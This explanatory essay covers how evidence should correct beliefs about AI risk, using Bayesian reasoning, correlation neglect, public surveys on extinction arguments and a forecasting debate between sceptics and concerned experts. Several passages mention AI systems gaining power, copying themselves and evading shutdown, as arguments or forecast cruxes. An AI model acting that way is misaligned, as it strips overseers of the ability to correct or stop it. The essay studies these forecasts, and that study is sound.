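# Correcting harmful false beliefs about AI risk with varied evidence

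## What a harmful false belief about AI risk is, and how varied evidence can correct it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make mistakes, people misuse them, and they sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend. The possible harms range from an invented citation in a court filing to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. Engineers, users and lawmakers have to act on beliefs about how likely these harms are, and some of those beliefs are false. For example, a user may trust a chatbot that makes mistakes far more often than she thinks, or a regulator may hold back a useful medical system because of a danger it does not pose.

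Researchers and campaigners have tried to correct such errors with information interventions, which are deliberate attempts to change beliefs by supplying evidence, arguments or feedback. It is fairly easy to find out whether people's answers change afterwards, but harder to tell whether the new answers are better, because experts dispute much of AI risk and neither more nor less worry is an improvement in itself.

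### Beliefs, credences and kinds of error

In everyday speech a person either believes a claim or doesn't. Philosophers also talk about a person's credence in a claim, which is how likely they think it is, from 0 to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes one approach that measures a credence's accuracy by its distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 100% and a false one as 0%. On this measure, a 90% credence in a true claim is more accurate than a 60% credence, although the person at 60% has not asserted anything false.

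A false belief, in the plain sense, is a wrong claim that someone accepts. For example, someone might believe that a certain model never invents citations when it does. A forecaster is miscalibrated if her probabilities don't match how often events happen, as when events she rates as 10% likely happen 40% of the time. It takes many forecasts to show this, because a single 10% event may happen by chance.

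Ignorance is different from holding a false belief. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) separated uninformed people, who hold no factual belief, from misinformed people, who confidently hold a wrong one. They gave about 300 Illinois residents a multiple-choice quiz on welfare and asked after each question how sure they were. Among those who correctly answered that 7% of American families were on welfare, 47% were very or fairly confident, compared with 74% of those who answered 25%. On five of the six questions, the people whose answers were least accurate were the most confident.

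Another group of about 300 heard the six correct facts instead of the quiz, and their views on cutting welfare did not differ detectably from those of people who had heard nothing. A more direct correction worked better in a follow-up experiment. Students first stated what share of the national budget they thought went to welfare and what share should. Half of them then learned the true share, which was usually lower than both their estimate and their preferred share, and these students stopped relying on their mistaken estimates when they judged welfare policy. That comparison included 66 students, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted. Both experiments measured policy preferences, so they provide indirect evidence of how much the factual beliefs changed.

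The distinction between not knowing something and holding a false belief about it also applies to AI. Someone who has no idea how often a chatbot errs can simply learn the figure, but someone who is sure that it hardly ever errs has to give up that belief first, and may have based other opinions on it.

### Which claims anyone can check

Belief change is any shift in what someone believes, towards the truth or away from it. A correction is a belief change that brings someone closer to an answer established independently of the persuader's opinion. Whether anyone can demonstrate a correction therefore depends on whether the claim has such an answer.

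Some claims can be checked now. For example, a tester can measure how often a model errs on a set of tasks by running it on them and counting the errors. The result is specific to that model and those tasks, so an accurate belief about last year's model may be false of this year's.

Some beliefs about AI risk are forecasts that can't be checked yet. For example, we don't know today whether an AI system will handle a company's accounts for a full year without human help by the end of 2030. We will know in 2031, provided that the forecaster wrote down in advance what would count. Until then, someone who raises her probability from 20% to 60% has changed her mind, but it is too early to call the change a correction.

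There are also claims that nobody can yet check, the best known being the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, explains the difficulty by separating randomness from ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but you also do not know what is on the other three sides. Of the six sides, one is certainly a star, two are certainly not, and three are unknown. Someone who had to give one probability might say a third, based on the sides already seen, but that number would not show how much of it was guesswork. There are no past cases of human extinction from AI to count, so most of the uncertainty about it comes from ignorance.

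The disagreement is correspondingly large. Lohn cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold gap. In another study, the median superforecaster (a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events) gave 0.38% for extinction by 2100. Lohn points out that the sceptics and the concerned could still agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is. If both give it a weight of 0.0005, the sceptics reach 0.1% by giving the case against a weight of 0.4995, and the concerned reach 25% by giving it only 0.0015 and treating the rest as unknown. This is only a mathematical possibility, and interviews suggest that the two groups also differ over the case for catastrophe. Asking people separately about evidence for, evidence against and ignorance would at least show where they disagree,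 though Lohn concedes that their answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

A study can show that a belief was corrected if the claim can be checked now, or if it is a forecast whose date has passed. For the chance of extinction, a study can show only that people changed their estimates. A sceptic who rises from 0.1% to 5% may have become more or less accurate, and so may a worrier who falls from 25% to 5%.

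Researchers can still do two useful things with the claims they can't check. First, they can look for inconsistencies. Someone who gives a 5% chance to extinction from AI by 2100 but a 3% chance to existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 has made a mistake, because extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, though researchers can't tell from this which number is wrong. Second, they can look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger disputed question. If a person's fear of extinction depends on whether models deceive their testers, researchers can study deception now. Correcting her belief about deception would still not establish that her new estimate of the chance of extinction was right.

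### When an error changes a decision

A consequential false belief is a false or badly miscalibrated belief that changes what its holder decides and causes real harm as a result. Many false beliefs are harmless. Kuklinski and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks the US Supreme Court has thirteen justices, which doesn't affect anything the person does. In contrast, Hochschild and Einstein (2014), in *It Isn't What We Don't Know that Gives Us Trouble*, describe how people who act politically on false beliefs about climate change can slow the response to it, with concrete harm to communities and nations.

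A simple rule, which meteorologists also use to decide when to protect against bad weather, makes this precise. Suppose a safeguard costs C and fully prevents a loss of L. It is worth using when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. For example, suppose a lawyer uses a chatbot to draft court filings. If checking a filing's citations costs 1 unit and submitting an invented citation costs 20, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an invented citation is above 1/20, or 5%.

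If the true chance is 10% and the lawyer believes it is 1%, she skips the check, which saves 1 unit per filing but loses 2 on average (10% of 20), so her error is consequential. If the true chance is 60% and she believes it is 30%, her error is larger, at 30 percentage points instead of 9, but it makes no difference because she checks either way. Exaggerated fear can also be consequential. If the true chance is 1% and she believes it is 10%, she uses 1 unit on the check to avoid an average loss of 0.2.

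The threshold depends on the decision, so the same false belief can be harmless for one person and harmful for another. It also depends on how well the safeguard works. If checking catches only half of the invented citations, the threshold doubles to 10%. The rule assumes a yes-or-no choice, but a lawyer deciding how many hours to spend on checking might well act differently at 30% and at 60%.

For the largest risks, whether a disagreement about probability matters depends largely on how much the safeguard costs. If a precaution costs a millionth of the loss, it is worth taking at any risk above 0.0001%. Sceptics who put the risk at 0.1% and concerned people who put it at 25% should then both take it, even though their estimates differ 250-fold and nobody can say who is right. If it costs a hundredth of the loss, the threshold is 1%, and only the concerned should take it.

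### How far a report should move a credence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should move a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, where a credence of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. As LessWrong's *Bayes' rule*, an explainer on an online forum, sets it out, one multiplies the prior odds (those held before the evidence) by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds (those to hold afterwards):

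posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a regulator has a 10% credence that a new model can help an amateur break into a company's network. A testing team then reports that it can. Such a report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, and the regulator's credence should rise to 4/13, or about 31%.

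Now a second team, with its own staff and tests, reports the same thing, again with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 16:9, a credence of 64%.

Suppose instead that the second report is a news story summarising the first. The story would have appeared whether or not the model has the ability, because it depends only on the first report. Once the regulator has read that report, the story has a likelihood ratio of 1, and her credence should stay at 31%. Reports that partly overlap fall in between. If the second team used its own staff but borrowed the first team's test questions, its report might have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise her credence to 47%.

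The number of sources is therefore a poor measure of diversity. A person who reads one report and four copies of it, and treats all five as independent, ends up over 99% confident when the evidence supports only 31% confidence. Evidence is diverse when it differs in source, kind or side of the argument, and its errors are at least partly independent. Two newspapers with opposite politics do not provide diverse evidence if both printed the same press release.

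Experts can copy one another without meaning to. Lohn describes two experts whose evidence supports catastrophe to degrees of 4.5% and 6%, with most of the remainder assigned to ignorance. If each has her own evidence, one standard way of combining them gives 7.8%, higher than either. If both have read the same articles, a method suited to finding where they agree gives 5.2%, between the two.

If the first team had instead reported that the model could not help an amateur, with a likelihood ratio of one quarter, the regulator's credence would have dropped from 10% to about 2.7%. If her threshold for requiring a safeguard was 5%, that one report would have changed her decision from requiring one to not requiring one.

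People can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree, however. If one person starts at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both accept two independent reports that each have a likelihood ratio of 4, they end at about 1.6% and 84%. Philosophers disagree about which starting credences are reasonable, a dispute the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of the priors. So if two people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, that is only weak evidence that either of them ignored it.

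### When repetition beats variety

More varied evidence is not always better, although the arithmetic above makes it look that way. The general idea that varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly than less varied evidence does is called the variety-of-evidence thesis, and it is false as a universal rule. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) discuss it in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*.

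The counterexamples come from cases where nobody is sure that the source works. In the model that Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, set up, an instrument is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument always gives the right result. An unreliable one gives results at random, and comes out positive with probability a whatever the truth. A second positive result from the same instrument then has two effects. It supports the hypothesis, and it also supports the reliability of the instrument, since a random device would be less likely to come out positive twice. Two positives from one instrument confirm more strongly than two positives from separate instruments when

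2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1

that is, when the instrument is doubtful to begin with and would seldom come out positive by chance.

The regulator's example shows how much this can matter. Suppose her evidence comes from an automated test that may or may not work, and that a single positive result always has a likelihood ratio of 4. Her credence then rises from 10% to 31% after one positive, as before. The effect of another positive depends on how a broken test behaves.

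| Chance that a broken test comes out positive | Prior chance that the test works | Credence after a second positive from a new run of the same test | Credence after a positive from a different test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 23% | 78% | 64% |
| 50% | 60% | 44% | 64% |
| 100% | 75% | 31% | 64% |

In the top row, repeating the same test gives stronger evidence than running a different one, because a broken test would rarely come out positive twice, so a second positive removes most of the doubt about the test. In the middle row, running a different test gives stronger evidence. In the bottom row, a broken test always comes out positive, so repeating it adds no more evidence than reading a copy of the first report.

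The bottom row is close to Claveau's (2013) objection, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, that unreliable sources are often biased instead of random. If the model treats them as systematically biased, the thesis holds again, though with complications when sources are only partly independent. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, by Osimani and Landes, shows that the thesis also fails for sources that lean towards positive results without always giving them, such as drug trials with a commercial sponsor. Repeating the same kind of study is better whenever a positive result from a biased study would carry more weight than one from an unbiased study, regardless of how strongly one suspects bias. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, found that the thesis can fail even when people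 hold ranges of probability instead of single numbers.

Bovens and Hartmann also describe a stranger case, in which a second positive result lowers confidence in the hypothesis. Someone uses one instrument they distrust to test two different predictions of the hypothesis. Both predictions are unlikely to come true even if the hypothesis is right, and the instrument, if broken, gives a positive result most of the time. Two positive results in a row then suggest that the instrument is broken.

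It is still a mistake to count copies of a report as separate evidence, because a new run of a test could give a different result and a copy could not. The models show that the best next piece of evidence depends on the doubt it has to settle. Running a test again may be the best way to address random error. But if the worry is a bias that would show up in every run, such as a developer's interest in a good result, more runs by the same developer add little and a different source is more useful.

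### People who count copied reports twice

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people actually discount copies. The 188 participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and since all four were equally reliable, the best answer was their average, 7.75.

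One group saw the four estimates separately. The other group saw the first computer's estimate of 12 and then three messages, each of which averaged that 12 with one of the other estimates: 10.5, 11 and 6. The second group had the same information, because they could work out the original estimates from the averages, and they had to pass a quiz on how the messages were produced before they could start. Someone who took the four messages at face value would answer 9.88, having counted the 12 several times. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds, in the direction of double counting, an error economists call correlation neglect.

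Most participants corrected for the repetition either almost fully or hardly at all, a split that the averages hide. Laziness doesn't seem to explain the error, since tripling the payments made people take longer but didn't improve their answers. The error disappeared when there were only two computers and one message to untangle. Participants could do the calculation once they noticed it was needed. When they switched between blended and separate estimates from round to round, which drew their attention to the shared source, the average error fell by roughly half.

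The true number in the round described above was 10, so the people who double counted came closer to it than those who reasoned correctly. Enke and Zimmermann note that this sometimes happens. Estimates based on double counting are right on average, but each one is too close to whatever the most repeated source reported. A single belief moving nearer to the truth is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning, and a fair test of an information intervention needs many questions.

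The experiment used numbers in a laboratory, and participants knew exactly who had copied whom. Readers of AI news seldom know that, which probably makes double counting harder to avoid outside the laboratory. A supplementary experiment with real newspaper reports of overlapping economic forecasts also found signs of it. Encouragingly, the remedy of telling people that several stories rest on one source takes little effort, though Enke and Zimmermann caution that such a reminder may work only for the subject it concerns.

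That caution reflects the difference between correcting a belief and changing an intellectual disposition, a lasting habit of thought (such as open-mindedness) that shows across many subjects. A reader who learns that five alarming stories about AI share one source has corrected one belief. Only separate tests on other subjects could show whether she has also acquired the habit of asking where stories come from.

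## Arguments about AI catastrophe shown to the public

Several groups have shown members of the public arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and asked them to estimate the probability before and afterwards. The studies show how far people's answers move and how much of that movement may be unrelated to the argument, but they can't show whether the arguments corrected anyone's beliefs.

### Short written arguments

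AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarises each argument in a few steps. In one argument, people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to gain power. These systems then control the future in ways that harm people.

The group tested the arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

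In the first poll, which listed counterarguments with each argument, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Those who lowered it had often called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts later removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates were fairly high overall, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

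The evidence for that rise is weak. If the arguments had no effect and people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would happen about 7% of the time, compared with about 1% for the 21 to 7 split in the first poll. So the evidence that estimates fell when people saw counterarguments is somewhat better than the evidence that they rose when people didn't. However, the first poll was tiny, and AI Impacts compared separate polls instead of randomly choosing who saw the counterarguments.

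AI Impacts also included a control text to see how people respond when given no real argument. The same introduction used for the other texts presented it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third highest for being compelling and third lowest for raising estimates.

The music text's high rating may be due to a misunderstanding. A reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* commented on LessWrong that the text is a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music, and people may have rated it as that. But two of the real arguments also did worse than the music text at raising estimates. With eleven texts and 500 people, each text had only about 45 readers, of whom perhaps nine raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so the order of the individual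 arguments could easily be due to chance.

The argument from expert opinion, that experts assign a substantial probability to human extinction (5%, for example), came last. Commenters pointed out that many participants had started above 5%. Someone who began at 24% and trusted the experts would sensibly have lowered their estimate, so a lower estimate doesn't show that people ignored or misunderstood the argument.

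The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. People whose answers depend on the format probably don't have a settled estimate to report, which makes an average rise of 1.3 points hard to interpret.

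Longer material had a larger effect. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023), a study for the advocacy group Existential Risk Observatory, showed 500 people news articles or videos warning about extinction from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Everyone saw a warning, so there was no control group. Georgiadis also counted participants whose estimates rose as affected and those whose estimates fell as unaffected. By that rule, the AI Impacts arguments would have affected 20% of people, and the 15% who became less worried would count as unaffected.

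### A public talk at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align with human values than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

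Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report on an anonymous survey that the audience took before and after a public event. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers used the middle of each range to calculate averages. They also asked people how confident they were in their answer and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

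The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people went up, 6 went down and 54 stayed in the same range. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority went from 93% to 96%. People who had heard less about the arguments beforehand moved further:

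| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as belief updating, and point out that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. The pattern in the table fits this interpretation. Under Bayes' rule, an argument that someone has already taken into account should not change their estimate again, so people new to the argument should change theirs the most.

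However, newcomers and people who had already heard a great deal about the arguments arrived with similar estimates. If the arguments raise people's estimates, the people who had heard them should have arrived more worried. By the end, newcomers tended to give higher estimates than the people who knew the subject best. The effect of the arguments may fade, or newcomers who choose to attend a talk with this title may be unusually worried to begin with. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who found the talk surprising may have concluded that they had known little before.

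Social pressure could produce much of the same pattern. People who have just spent an hour listening to a speaker may report more worry and more certainty than they would the next morning. Anonymity helps, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that it can't remove the pressure. The link between higher estimates and higher confidence doesn't show which explanation is right, because a good argument and a persuasive atmosphere could both make people more worried and more sure. The welfare quiz by Kuklinski and colleagues also showed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

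The audience was also far from typical. Its average starting estimate was about three times that of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, whose average was 16.2% and median was 5%. Self-selection alone can't explain why the same people gave higher answers an hour later, but a different audience might have reacted differently. About half of the people in the room are missing from the matched results, and we don't know whether their estimates changed.

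The cause remains unclear mainly because there was no control group. Random noise probably doesn't explain the result, since 29 moves up against 6 down is far more lopsided than the 20% against 15% in the AI Impacts poll. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, but this compares the observed share of upward moves with an even split. The ratio is strong evidence that people tended to move up, but it doesn't show whether the argument or the occasion moved them. A comparison audience could have heard a talk about AI that didn't mention catastrophe, much as some of the AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) read a news article of that kind.

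Both authors took part in the event, and Soares argues publicly for the conclusion the audience moved towards. Their involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong, and they disclose their roles and list many of these limitations themselves. But they chose the questions and interpreted the answers, and a researcher with no stake in the result might have been slower to call the change updating. A better test would ask the audience again a month later and also ask them to explain the best counterargument.

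### One side or both

People's estimates fell in the AI Impacts study, which listed counterarguments without replies, but rose in the Harvard study, where Soares had the chance to reply to counterarguments.

Research on persuasion suggests that the replies may matter. A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions arguments against it. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) analysed 107 studies with 20,111 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between the two (a correlation of −0.002). But results varied a lot between studies, and a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27.

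Some of this variation depends on whether the message answers the objections it raises. *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* found that two-sided messages persuade more than one-sided messages when they rebut the objections, and less when they don't. *Testing a model of message sidedness* found the same order in an experiment across 17 messages. This matches the AI results, although O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that such conditions seldom make a message's effect predictable.

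In June 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun publicly debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. At the start, 67% of the audience agreed that it does, according to the post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates, the organiser, reports a 3-point swing towards the sceptics on its page *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Readers of the post noted that 92% of the audience had said they could change their minds, and that the voting system failed at the end, so the swing may be within the margin of error.

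Anyone who wants people to hold accurate beliefs, and not just to persuade them, has reason to show both sides, because varied evidence includes evidence from each side. But if people are swayed partly by which side replies last, a presentation of both sides can still push them in one direction. Researchers could address this by letting each side answer the other and randomizing the order.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

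Some critics worry that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Researchers can test this claim now.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed people five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing style the same across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

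The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points.

The main sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where ratings of the impact of present harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the same rating was 0.11 higher than in the control group. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely in that experiment.

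A commentator concluded in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the claim that long-term AI risks distract from present ones "simply is not true". The experiments do not support a conclusion that strong. Participants rated each risk on its own scale and could worry about both without having to choose, whereas a legislature has limited time and a funder has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also distinguishes individual concern from the priorities of institutions. Hoes concludes, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones.

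Campaigners may also prefer to talk about present harms because these move more people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the most effective. They recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a suicide linked to conversations with a chatbot, but acknowledge that such stories can make people overestimate how common these deaths are. Such a campaign could get more people to act while making their beliefs about that risk less accurate.

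### Why these studies can't measure accuracy about extinction

Suppose we somehow knew the best possible estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The Harvard audience's average moved from 50.5% to 56.9%, which would be an improvement only if the best estimate were above the halfway point, 53.7%. For Georgiadis's participants, who moved from 13.5% to 20.3%, the halfway point is 16.9%. If the best estimate were 30%, Georgiadis's participants would have become more accurate on average and the Harvard audience less accurate, even though both became more worried. (The questions differed, so the best estimates would probably differ too.)

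Expert opinion can't settle whether the average Harvard attendee's estimate became more accurate. The estimate moved further from the AI researchers' median of 5%, but someone who accepts Soares's argument would say it moved closer to the truth. Using either the median or the argument as the standard assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

Waiting may not settle the Harvard question either. It has no end date, so the answer never becomes "no", however long the world goes without a catastrophe. The question also covers only the case where AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, so if governments restrain them, nobody will find out what would have happened otherwise.

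The researchers could have learned more by adding questions with known answers. For example, Kestin and Soares could have asked the audience for the 2023 survey's median estimate before and after telling them about it. An attendee whose answer changed from 50% to 5% would have corrected a false belief about what AI researchers think, whatever the true chance of extinction is.

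## A long debate between people who disagreed about AI risk

The audiences in those studies mostly spent between a few minutes and an hour on the arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, brought together 22 informed people who disagreed about AI and had them debate for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that even after this longer debate, neither side moved far towards the other.

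The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. It followed a 2022 tournament in which four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The researchers published the project alongside a second study in *Risk Analysis*, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

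The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the Institute expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The sceptics also read essays making the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts, so they saw more of the other side's material than the concerned participants did.

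The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or yearly world output stayed below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A world in which AI took control but left most people alive would not count.

| Estimated chance of existential catastrophe | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
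| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group.

### Why the estimates moved

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the debate explains only some of this. Three of the six, one of whom went from 60% to 30%, cited how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Someone who followed the news that spring might have lowered their estimate without joining the project. Because there was no comparison group, the researchers can't separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the news.

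One concerned participant, who lowered their probability of catastrophe from 65% to 55%, did credit the discussions, which had made a takeover that leaves humans alive seem more plausible. Such a takeover didn't count as a catastrophe, so this person may have been nearly as worried about AI as before.

Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One sceptic started at 0.1% and went up after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed much later. This person then came partway back down, to 0.2%, after working out that the economic part of the definition implied the deaths of at least 85% of the population. The sceptic had corrected a misunderstanding of the question, but nobody can say whether 0.2% was closer to the truth than 0.1%.

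### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations about the years to 2030, different expectations about the longer term, and different worldviews.

To test for poor engagement, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' arguments included that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants attributed all of these to the sceptics. The sceptics named several of the concerned group's main arguments, such as the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of controlling what AI systems aim for.

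However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the group's own first argument, that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right. The omission is important because that argument is the mirror image of the sceptics' own leading argument. The researchers also judged for themselves how similar the lists were. Asking outsiders to guess which side had written each summary would have been a stricter test. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

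### How to measure a crux

If the groups disagreed about AI's risks because they expected different things by 2030, then events before 2030 should bring them together. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the chance of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person should think if it didn't happen, using a rule of probability. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux event,

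P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

The rule holds because a catastrophe must come either with C or without it. Someone's present credence must therefore equal the average of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who expects the evidence to raise their credence on average should raise it now.

During the project, one sceptic told an opponent that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the sceptic's own forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. The sceptic then realised that the forecast was probably already too low, and multiplied it by ten.

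Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does this, her estimate will rise to 28%. By the rule, her estimate must fall to 15.7% if AI doesn't, so that a 35% chance of rising 8 points and a 65% chance of falling 4.3 points cancel out.

Although the average movement is always zero, some questions move people much more than others. The value of information measures how much, whichever direction the movement takes:

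value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new credence p is from an old credence q:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With logarithms to base 10, the divergence is 0.0080 for Alice's rise to 28% and 0.0027 for her fall to 15.7%. The question's value to her is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. That number is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers compare it with the value of a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For Alice, the crystal ball's value is 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% of what she could learn. Questions that ranked near the top for the concerned group scored about the same.

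### Why a leading crux closes so little of the gap

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. This is close to Alice's question. One of its two versions was the best crux available for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

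The researchers illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

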